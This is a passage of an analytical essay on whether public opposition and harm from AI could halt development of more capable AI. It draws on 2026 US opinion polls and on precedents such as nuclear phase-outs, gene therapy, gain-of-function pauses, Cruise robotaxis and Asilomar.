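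This gain gives employers a reason to pay for more capable AI. Suppose a model can do the routine half of an analyst's work. The employer can hire fewer analysts, but it needs a model that can do the other half too if it wants to replace them all. The employer's payments give developers revenue, and the prospect of larger payments attracts investors to fund the next model. Workers' victories mostly don't reduce this funding by a comparable amount. The Hollywood agreements changed what studios could do with AI but took little money away from the companies that build it.

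For a rough estimate, suppose each missing white-collar job would have cost an employer $100,000 a year, AI accounts for a third of the 1.5 million, and employers pass on a fifth of their savings to AI developers. The developers would then earn $10 billion a year from replacing those workers, far less than the hundreds of billions they are spending. They also earn money from the many customers who use AI without replacing anyone. But if investors expect to recover much of their money from labour savings, they must expect AI to replace far more people than it has so far.

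Those expectations could give workers some influence over how capable AI becomes. Investors might stop funding more capable systems if they expected governments to forbid large-scale replacement of workers. The Free Systems essay predicts that serious job losses will lead to demands roughly like this, including bans on AI in particular sectors, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and much higher taxes. Bans in only a few sectors would probably not be enough to stop the funding.

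Other remedies would give workers a reason to let AI continue. The economic adviser Gene Sperling wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services, and people in those jobs would depend on the gains continuing. A bipartisan nonprofit, described in ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026), aims to help people who lose work to AI. In a post for LSE, Caprettini and Voth recommend welfare and alternative employment instead of slowing the adoption of technology. If their finding about factory towns applies today, such help would also make people less likely to revolt.

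Some observers expect workers' anger to be much more powerful. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, predicts that it will reshape global politics more than anything else in the coming years. The sociologist Alex Hanna, interviewed by Hayes (2026) in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, calls AI a "cudgel against the working class". In Hanna's view, AI can hurt workers it never replaces, which fits the slower wage growth that Edlich and Slok found. These workers are easier to organise than people who were never hired, because they have jobs and can strike. But a union whose members are losing pay would probably ask first for a share of the gains, which an employer can grant while continuing to buy better AI.

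If unemployment rose by two points and most voters blamed AI, developers' spending would show whether workers' resistance is stronger than employers' incentive to use AI. If developers kept spending more on more capable systems afterwards, the incentive would have outweighed the resistance. A fall in spending would show the opposite only if resistance had caused it, since a financial crash could also reduce spending. The evidence that resistance was the cause would be persuasive if employers cancelled AI contracts because of new laws or strikes, and developers then cut back training while investors were still funding other technologies freely. A drop in the number of offices using AI would not be enough, because resistance can reduce the use of a technology, as it did with threshing machines near the Swing riots, without stopping its development.

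## What surveys show people want

Opposition to AI at work mostly limits how employers use it, but the wider public could want more than that. In the autumn of 2026, several pollsters in the United States asked people whether they would stop AI from becoming more capable. Clear majorities wanted development to slow down, but support for stopping it ranged from 30 to 68 percent, depending on the question.

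### Slowing down and stopping

In a survey by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27 percent thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders also report that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

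CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a September poll that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, and more chose slowing down than stopping.

Three other polls found majorities for stronger measures. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that asked people whether they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Common Dreams reports a poll by the firm Data for Progress on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October the results of a poll by the public affairs firm Bryson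 Gillette that asked voters about companies building superintelligent AI.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64 percent too fast, 27 percent about right, 8 percent too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Which of four options is closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30 percent stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, 47 percent slow down |
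| Data for Progress | Published in September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Do you support the Sanders and Casar bill? | 68 percent support, 25 percent oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Do you support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58 percent oppose |
| Blue Rose Research | Published 28 November | Just over 2,000 adults | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing? | 58 percent would |

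Quinnipiac's 30 percent and Blue Rose's 58 percent could both reflect the same public opinion. If opinion didn't change between the two polls and everyone who chose "stop" would also push the button, the other 28 points must come mostly from people who preferred slowing down. If all 28 points came from that group, about six in ten of its members would stop AI when asked only whether to push the button.

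A button is also an unusually easy way to stop AI. It needs no inspectors, and it presumably works in China as well as in the United States. Someone who would push it might still vote against a law that bound only American companies.

Some of the proposed halts would also be temporary. The halt in Quinnipiac's survey would last until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and a developer might say it had done that within weeks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of American adults in favour of an immediate pause until safety was proven, a standard developers might never meet. The same person could easily agree to both halts, but only the longer one would threaten Chalmers's conclusion, and their lengths might differ as much as a month and a century.

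### Who asked, and in what words

Data for Progress, which ran the poll on the bill, is a progressive organisation as well as a polling firm. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the poll without naming an outside sponsor. The bill had support from 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 63 percent of Republicans. Respondents had to give one answer to a proposal with two parts, a pause and a ban, so the 68 percent who supported it may include people who wanted only one of them.

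Support for a ban also depends on how the question defines superintelligence. Common Dreams describes the bill as banning programs that could surpass human cognition and resist human attempts to shut them down. Hardly anyone wants a machine that resists being shut down, so a question using this definition would attract more support for a ban than one about very intelligent machines in general. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban, so most people were hearing about the idea for the first time when pollsters asked about it.

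Bryson Gillette, which sells communications advice, published its survey under its own name. It benefits from a striking result about public opinion, though that doesn't make the result wrong. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mentioning strategy and persuasion could easily make people think of manipulation, and 61 percent of respondents believed humans would keep little or no control over such a system.

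Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, people ranked international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations above the companies. A voter might therefore oppose superintelligence built by OpenAI but accept it from a public project. Meeting that objection would change who builds superintelligence but would not stop its development.

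Many polls also leave out the drawbacks of a safeguard. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but an off switch sounds as if it has no drawbacks. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent also supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The Quinnipiac result is better evidence that people would accept some delay, though it doesn't show how much.

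The drawback of slowing AI development that politicians mention most often is competition with China, and it seems to persuade only a minority of voters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a 2024 poll in which three out of four voters were sceptical of racing China without domestic regulation. But "careful" in the Fox News poll could mean anything from a few extra tests to a long pause, and few voters would say they favour careless development.

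### Present harm or feared harm

If harm from today's AI makes people want to slow AI development, those who blame AI for a harm should be more likely to want limits. Many people do blame AI. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 63 percent of voters said AI hurts privacy, while 13 percent said it helps. For American job creation, 56 percent said it hurts and 21 percent said it helps.

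But the worry about jobs is largely about the future. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 percent of Americans expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, far more than could already have lost work to it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, said his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. The harm he feared had not yet happened to him, but it was much closer to his daily life than human extinction.

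One survey does link worry about jobs to support for restricting AI. CBS News (2026) interviewed 2,500 adults in March and found that more of them wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it. People who expected AI to reduce jobs were more likely than others to want restrictions. Worry about jobs may lead people to want limits, but people who already dislike AI may also be readier to believe that it will destroy jobs. The question was about the use of AI, so we can't tell from the answers whether people wanted to limit its capability.

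Many people also fear much more capable systems. Quinnipiac found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to compare two dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Rules about who may use AI, and for what, could reassure many of those more concerned about human misuse without limiting how capable AI becomes.

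Some people object even to the future that developers hope for. In the Blue Rose survey, 65 percent rejected a world without work and only 20 percent welcomed it. On another question, 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo argues that Americans are rejecting AI that works as its makers intend, and thinks there may be a case for a pause. Better safety research would not answer this objection, because these people would not want a machine that could do everyone's job even if it were perfectly safe. Their objection is therefore closer to an objection to capability than most complaints about AI are. Still, a law that reserved jobs for humans could satisfy someone who wants to keep working, and fewer than half of respondents, 45 percent, wanted no superintelligent agents to exist at all.

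Comparing age groups gives a rough test of whether personal harm makes people want to slow AI down. If it does, young adults should be especially keen to do so, because they have had the most trouble finding first jobs. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI cooled this year after improving for two years, most of all among young adults. Ortutay and Sanders also report more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 or older. But Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports the opposite pattern on speed. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to say AI was advancing too quickly, at 79 percent, although they have the least to fear from a shortage of entry-level jobs.

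In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast (76 versus 54 percent), though being a Democrat does not expose anyone to more AI. In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted around the start of June, the gap was only five points (71 versus 66 percent). The gap may have widened because President Trump opposed a slowdown, or the two pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

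Polls found little change in public opinion after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a widely reported warning incident. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found 63 percent holding that view in February, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Pew also recorded 16 percent who were not sure. In a cleaner comparison, Quinnipiac found in September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

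Worry about the risks did grow, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The break-in harmed few members of the public directly, so it may have made people take the dangers of AI more seriously without changing what they expected from AI in their own lives.

### What experiments add

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a harm changed anyone's mind, because the researchers decide at random who learns about it. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used this method in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) to test the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software.

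Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk increased concern about it without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

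The result is encouraging for the coalition of people with different grievances against AI, since its members can warn about extinction without distracting the public from jobs or privacy. It gives less support to the idea that one kind of worry turns into the other. Reading a headline is also much milder than losing a job. And Hoes and Gilardi's finding is about worry, which may not lead people to demand limits.

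Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung came closer to testing the effect of an AI incident in *Algorithmic Transference* (2023). In 13 studies with 3,724 people, they told participants about a failure in a public service, such as the allocation of benefits, and varied whether an AI system or a person was responsible. Participants generalised more from the AI's failure to other AI systems than from the person's failure to other people. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

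One faulty program can damage the reputation of others, which would help a local harm grow into distrust of AI in general. But someone who distrusts every program that allocates benefits may want a human official to do the job instead, which would limit how AI is used rather than how capable it becomes. To find out whether incidents create support for capability limits, researchers could show some randomly chosen participants a report of a real incident, then ask all participants whether they would restrict the use involved, stop the training of more capable models, do both or do neither. Asking again a year later would show whether any effect lasted.

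### Opinion in China and elsewhere

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most of the countries surveyed. In Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34 percent across all 25 countries.

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a survey by the public relations firm Edelman, included China, which Pew's survey did not. In China, 54 percent of people embraced the growing use of AI and 10 percent rejected it. In the United States, 17 percent embraced it and 49 percent rejected it.

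Edelman asked about using AI, and people who like using it may still want a limit on how capable it becomes. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. But Chinese opinion would still be much more favourable than American opinion even after a large adjustment for this. If public pressure were the only restraint on developers, it would probably stop those in the United States but not their Chinese rivals. China's government could still accept limits for reasons of its own.

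### Priorities and everyday use

A majority may want something but do little to get it if they care more about other things. Through 2025, hardly anyone mentioned AI when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. AI became more prominent during the 2026 election campaign, but largely because of data centres, which voters can oppose because of their electricity bills rather than concern about AI itself.

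Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to vote for. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party. A politician from either party could try to win over that last group by promising to slow AI down. Until one does so convincingly, this group's distrust gives neither party much reason to fear losing votes over AI.

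Meanwhile, Americans are using AI more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68 percent use it for personal purposes, up from 45 percent in late 2024. Among employed adults, 44 percent use it for work, and nearly a third say their job requires it. Some use at work is therefore not voluntary, but the increase in personal use is hard to reconcile with a wish to get rid of AI altogether.

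Using AI is easier to reconcile with supporting a limit on its capabilities. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, regularly uses AI to create assignments and is deeply concerned about its effects on children. If developers stopped making more capable models tomorrow, she could keep using the ones she has. Until they stop, customers who pay for AI help fund the next model, even if they would tell a pollster they don't want one.

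Many people also doubt that their opinion will make any difference. The Future of Life Institute found that most Americans expected superhuman AI to be developed, though most wanted a pause. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78 percent thought AI companies were promoting AI use to gain more power. Theusch said that he couldn't control what happened with AI and that it was going to evolve. Someone who feels that way can sincerely tell a pollster that AI should stop and still see no point in joining a campaign or changing her vote.

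## Whether earlier technologies were given up after they did harm

People can tell a pollster that AI should stop without ever having to act on it. Governments, companies and scientists have had to make that choice about other technologies, sometimes after people died. Grace's list of slowed technologies suggests that they often choose caution, but we also need to know whether harm from an early version kept people from building a more powerful one, and for how long. Six technologies had very different histories in this respect:

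| Technology | Harm | Reaction | Reach | Duration | Effect on more advanced versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Accidents in 1979, 1986 and 2011 | Italy and Germany closed all their reactors | Some countries, but not France or China | Since 1990 in Italy, since 2023 in Germany | Slower and costlier in the West, but work continued elsewhere |
| Gene therapy | A trial volunteer died in 1999 | Regulators halted some trials and tightened oversight | Mainly the United States | Several years | Researchers found safer methods |
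| Strep A vaccines | Vaccinated children fell ill in the 1960s | Regulators blocked human trials | United States | About three decades | Largely blocked |
| Gain-of-function virus research | Laboratory accidents in 2014, but nobody fell ill | The government stopped funding some work | US federal money only | Three years | Work resumed under review |
| Robotaxis | A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023 | California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner later closed the business | One company | Permanent for Cruise | A competitor expanded |
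| Recombinant DNA | None, only feared | Scientists paused some experiments | Worldwide | About seven months | Work resumed under safety rules |

### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

The three best-known reactor accidents did very different amounts of damage. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl left 3,110 square kilometres too contaminated to live in, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016). The Japanese government confirmed one death from radiation after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

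Public reaction to nuclear accidents has not depended much on the damage they did. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* reports that American accidents before Three Mile Island had killed people but attracted far less attention, and that European countries' reactions to Chernobyl were unrelated to how badly the radiation had affected them. Three Mile Island was more alarming because *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and because the plant's spokesmen kept having to retract their reassurances. Support for building more nuclear plants fell from about 60 percent to about 45 percent.

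Italy went furthest in giving up nuclear power. In a 1987 referendum, 70 to 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and the last two of the country's four plants closed in 1990. A government elected in 2008 planned new plants, but 94 percent of voters rejected them in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

However, the Italian programme was already in trouble before Chernobyl. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes how difficulty finding sites had delayed it for years. Of the four power stations the national utility had ordered, only one had a realistic chance of completion, and work on it was extremely slow. Italian voters were therefore giving up much less than French voters would have.

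Italians also kept using nuclear electricity, which they bought from neighbouring countries. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) calls Italy one of Europe's largest consumers of nuclear power from abroad. A country that refused to build advanced AI could likewise keep using foreign models, and its payments would help fund their successors.

Italy's refusal may now be ending. In September 2026 the Senate voted 81 to 51 to let the government draw up rules for new reactors. The law doesn't authorise anyone to build one, but World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026) reports that a group of French and Italian companies hopes to have the first running by 2035. If they succeed, Italy will have gone 45 years without generating its own nuclear power. In a June 2026 survey, about 55 percent of Italians supported next-generation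 plants, and support was strongest among those too young to remember Chernobyl. A refusal that depends on memories of a disaster may weaken as new generations replace those who lived through it.

Germany gave up nuclear power after reversing its policy twice. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, the coalition formed after the 1998 election planned to phase out nuclear energy, a new government cancelled the plan in 2009, and Germany restored it in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. The country then had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. It shut eight of them immediately and the last three in April 2023.

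AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and that the extra air pollution caused 1,100 early deaths a year. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents saved Germany $0.2 billion a year. Germans gave up a valuable technology despite these losses, which supports Grace's view that economic forces are weaker than people usually think.

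Dismantling Germany's reactors has made the decision to close them harder to reverse. In June 2026, former plant managers asked the government to restart some of them, citing a study that found up to 14 could return to service. But the managers conceded that the power companies had no interest in restarting them under current rules, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). A ban on AI would be easier to undo, because a developer could store a finished model on a few disks and researchers would still remember how they had trained it.

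### France, China and the role of cost

France began its large nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and still got about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors in 2023. The French public was no fonder of nuclear power than people in countries that turned against it. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* suggests that French anti-nuclear protesters failed because they lacked a political party's support and a broader coalition, whereas the German movement found an ally in the Green Party. Anger at AI may similarly have little effect unless AI's opponents find allies.

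China stopped approving new reactors for about a year and a half after Fukushima, then resumed. It now has 64 operable reactors and 37 under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* reports that construction began on ten reactors in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Over the past 20 years, China gained about 50 reactors while the rest of the world lost about 50, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. The world's reactors nevertheless generated more electricity in 2025 than ever before.

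Accidents do not explain all of the decline of nuclear power in the West. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Americans have completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. New construction had therefore almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Even France, which never turned against nuclear power, has begun only one reactor since 1991, at Flamanville, and took 17 years to connect it to the grid.

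Accidents probably did more to delay plants that were already planned or under construction. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that Chernobyl slowed the worldwide growth in the number of plants, mainly because construction took longer in democracies. As a result, countries kept older and less safe plants running. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large reserves of fossil fuel. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) describes later work by Makarin, Qian and Wang on how fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the disaster to lobby against new plants. These groups had the means and a financial reason to keep opposing nuclear power. AI's closest competitors are the workers it might replace, who have much less money for lobbying.

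Fear and cost are also hard to separate, because public fear led to stricter safety rules, and regulators sometimes changed the rules while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds that a shortage of orders kept reactors expensive. Manufacturers normally learn by building, so each doubling of the total they have built cuts the cost per unit by a constant percentage. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, an industry that goes from 10 plants to 80 doubles its total three times and brings the cost per plant down to about 51 percent of what it was (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An industry that stops at 20 plants only gets it down to 80 percent. Refusing to use a technology can therefore hold back its development even if nobody forbids research.

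Opposition also stopped some reactors of more advanced design. In 1985 West Germany finished a fast breeder, a type that can produce more fuel than it consumes, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The state government would not license it, and the federal government abandoned the project in 1991 before it produced any power. Russia still runs two fast reactors. Harm and fear thus kept a more advanced technology out of one country but didn't stop other countries from developing it.

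### Gene therapy and a vaccine

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old with a rare liver disease. He had a mild form, which he controlled with diet and drugs, but volunteered for a gene therapy trial that might help babies with the severe form. In September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later. The US Food and Drug Administration found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules, and in January 2000 it halted all human trials at their institute.

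In a later setback, some children developed leukaemia after French doctors used gene therapy to treat them for a deadly immune disorder. In 2003 the FDA suspended more than two dozen American trials that used similar methods.

Researchers responded by looking for safer ways to deliver genes. The laboratory of James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania trial, identified one of the viruses now used to deliver them. That virus carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease that the FDA approved in 2019. The FDA had approved its first gene therapies in 2017, and in 2023 it approved a sickle cell treatment that edits patients' own genes. Gelsinger's death may account for some of the 18 years before the first approval, but researchers would have had to solve other problems with the methods of 1999 anyway.

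Gene therapy recovered partly because many patients had no good alternative, and their families wanted a version that worked. People who have lost work or privacy to AI may not want an improved version of it.

Of these six cases, the vaccine against group A streptococcus, a common bacterium, is the clearest example of harm from an early version blocking a better one. In the 1960s, three children developed rheumatic fever after receiving an experimental version. The FDA then banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though, as Grace notes, the infection kills 500,000 people a year worldwide.

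The streptococcus ban had few powerful opponents. Most people who die of the infection live in poor countries, and doctors in rich countries can treat a sore throat with penicillin. Regulators also had little reason to take a risk. AI Impacts observes that people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for rejecting something that would have helped. If governments created an agency to license new AI models, its officials would have the same reason to reject them, but they would face companies and investors with far more at stake than the makers of a streptococcus vaccine.

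### The pause on virus research

Soares cites the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research after COVID-19 as a reason to doubt that governments learn from disasters. Yet the United States had paused some of this work before the pandemic. In 2011, two research teams modified a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. After an outcry, flu researchers voluntarily suspended such experiments for about a year. In 2014, government laboratories may have exposed dozens of their own staff to live anthrax, and they shipped a flu sample they had accidentally contaminated with the bird flu virus.

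In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, although nobody had fallen ill. The order halted 21 projects, but officials later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing proposals case by case. President Trump ordered a new suspension in May 2025, about five years after the Covid-19 pandemic began.

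The 2014 pause limited capability, since it was meant to keep researchers from creating more dangerous viruses. It was easy to impose because the American government paid for most of the work and could stop paying. The pause did not bind private laboratories or other countries. Private investors pay for most frontier AI development, so the government could not halt it by withholding grants and would probably have to pass a law.

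### Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are the closest of these precedents because they are a form of AI. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month, California suspended Cruise's permits, and regulators accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging.

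Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, not the accident. But the accident and Cruise's handling of it had kept the company from competing for more than a year.

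Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and grew from 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. It had also expanded after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Nine months after her death, Waymo opened a paid taxi service in Tempe and neighbouring suburbs. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Waymo kept growing after Cruise's accident, although Longoni and colleagues' experiments, in which people generalised from one AI system's failure to others, suggest that the accident might have damaged Waymo too. Regulators could blame Cruise's conduct, and passengers could switch to a competitor with a better record. A weakness shared by every leading AI model would be harder to blame on one company, so an incident caused by it might provoke a broader reaction.

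### Asilomar and restraint before harm

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

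About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume with precautions that matched its risks, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do yet. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no evidence of danger appeared. By 1982, people with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

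The moratorium reached further than any of the reactions to actual harm, even though nobody had been hurt. The few scientists who could do the experiments knew one another and depended on the same journals and funders. The moratorium was also short, and its organisers always intended the research to continue. They worried about specific risks that further experiments could measure, so they could tell when restraint was no longer necessary. Italian voters set no such test for nuclear power, which may be one reason their refusal lasted much longer.

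Asilomar therefore shows that foresight can lead every capable developer to hold back for a few months, but it is weak evidence about whether such restraint can last for decades. It also doesn't support the idea that people hold back only after suffering harm. If researchers stop developing advanced AI because they fear what it might do, they could be acting much as the researchers at Asilomar did, and harm from earlier systems might have little to do with their decision.

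### Why some refusals lasted

Visible victims help start the rejection of a technology but do little to explain how long the rejection lasts. Gene therapy recovered even though Gelsinger was publicly known and his father testified before the Senate. Germany still has no working reactors, although Fukushima had no visible victims there.

The availability of substitutes explains more. Italy could burn gas and import electricity, Germany could burn coal, and doctors could treat strep infections with penicillin. People with fatal genetic diseases often had no alternative. The most obvious substitutes for a more capable AI model are the model people already have and the human workers who did the job before. These would make a capability limit fairly painless for many users at first. But if one country kept improving its models, companies elsewhere might no longer be able to compete using older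 models and human workers.

A technology's strategic value influences which countries give it up and for how long. France chose nuclear power because it had little oil, and Italy's government cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine among its reasons for returning to it. Even at Three Mile Island, the undamaged reactor is due to reopen to supply electricity for Microsoft's data centres. Data & Society's *In Pennsylvania, a Nuclear Revival for an Uncertain AI Future* reports that some residents fear another accident and expect large corporations to benefit most. Governments already treat AI as a source of economic and military power, which gives them a reason to end any restraint on it early.

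A refusal can be enforced when there are few producers and violations are easy to detect. Nobody can secretly build a nuclear power station in Italy, and in 1974 a few dozen laboratories could monitor one another. But being able to enforce a decision doesn't ensure that governments or scientists will stand by it. Germany enforced its phase-out well and still reversed it after an election.

With so few cases, we can't measure how much each feature matters. Nuclear power in Italy had a substitute, visible damage, few producers and easily detected plants all at once, so we can't tell which of these was essential to its long absence.

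### The problem of choosing examples

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often societies hold back from technologies, because plans that nobody carried out are less well known than weapons that armies used. Few people have heard that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Some decisions to hold back may also have left no public record.

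Maas adds that people misread the cases they do know about, because they tend to assume that a project dropped by a government would never have worked. Sometimes that is true, but governments have also stopped projects because of risk, treaties, public pressure or infighting among officials. In Chalmers's terms, people may be mistaking a manifestation obstacle for a structural one.

People who collect examples of restraint can overestimate how common it is. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of its effects on others. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint works, but not how often it happens. Maas lists about 160 possible cases, which would be 80 percent of the total if there were 200 comparable technologies, but only 1 percent if there were 16,000.

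The best-known examples are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember an accident if the technology was abandoned afterwards. Many people remember the burning of the airship *Hindenburg* in 1937, partly because passenger airships then disappeared. Fewer remember the 1954 crashes of the Comet, the first jet airliner, because other jets soon carried people all over the world. Nuclear power is famous for the same reason as the *Hindenburg*, so it is probably an unusually favourable example for the view that harm stops a technology.

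Some of Maas's cases also have more ordinary explanations. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which would have put off many drivers anyway. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the same essay, Maas acknowledges that many of the cases need further analysis.

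Restraint may seldom be a reaction to harm, even if it is much more common than people think. Most of the abandoned projects Maas describes had not injured anyone. Governments dropped them because they foresaw danger, found them too expensive or quarrelled over them. These cases are good evidence against the claim that people build everything they can, but weaker evidence that lost jobs or leaked records will stop people building more advanced AI.

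A fairer test would select technologies for the harm they did early on, regardless of whether people later gave them up. Researchers could list every technology that killed or injured people in its first 20 years of use, draw a random sample and record whether more powerful versions followed. The list would include cars, aeroplanes, X-rays and electric wiring, which people kept improving after early deaths.

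### How far the cases carry over to AI

AI has some of the features that made reactors easy to stop. Only a few organisations can train the most capable models, and they need enormous data centres. AI Impacts expects lessons from nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that governments can track. Even then, inspectors would find AI training harder to recognise than a nuclear reactor, because a data centre that trains an AI model may look much like one that updates a search engine.

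Other features of AI make restraint less likely. Maas notes that countries and companies find it easier to abandon a technology that takes a long time to develop and earns nothing along the way. Nuclear-powered aircraft fit that description, but AI developers can sell each model while they work on the next. He adds that control by a single institution and public aversion also make a technology easier to abandon, and in 2022 he thought these were weaker or absent for AI. Public aversion is clearly stronger now, at least in the United States.

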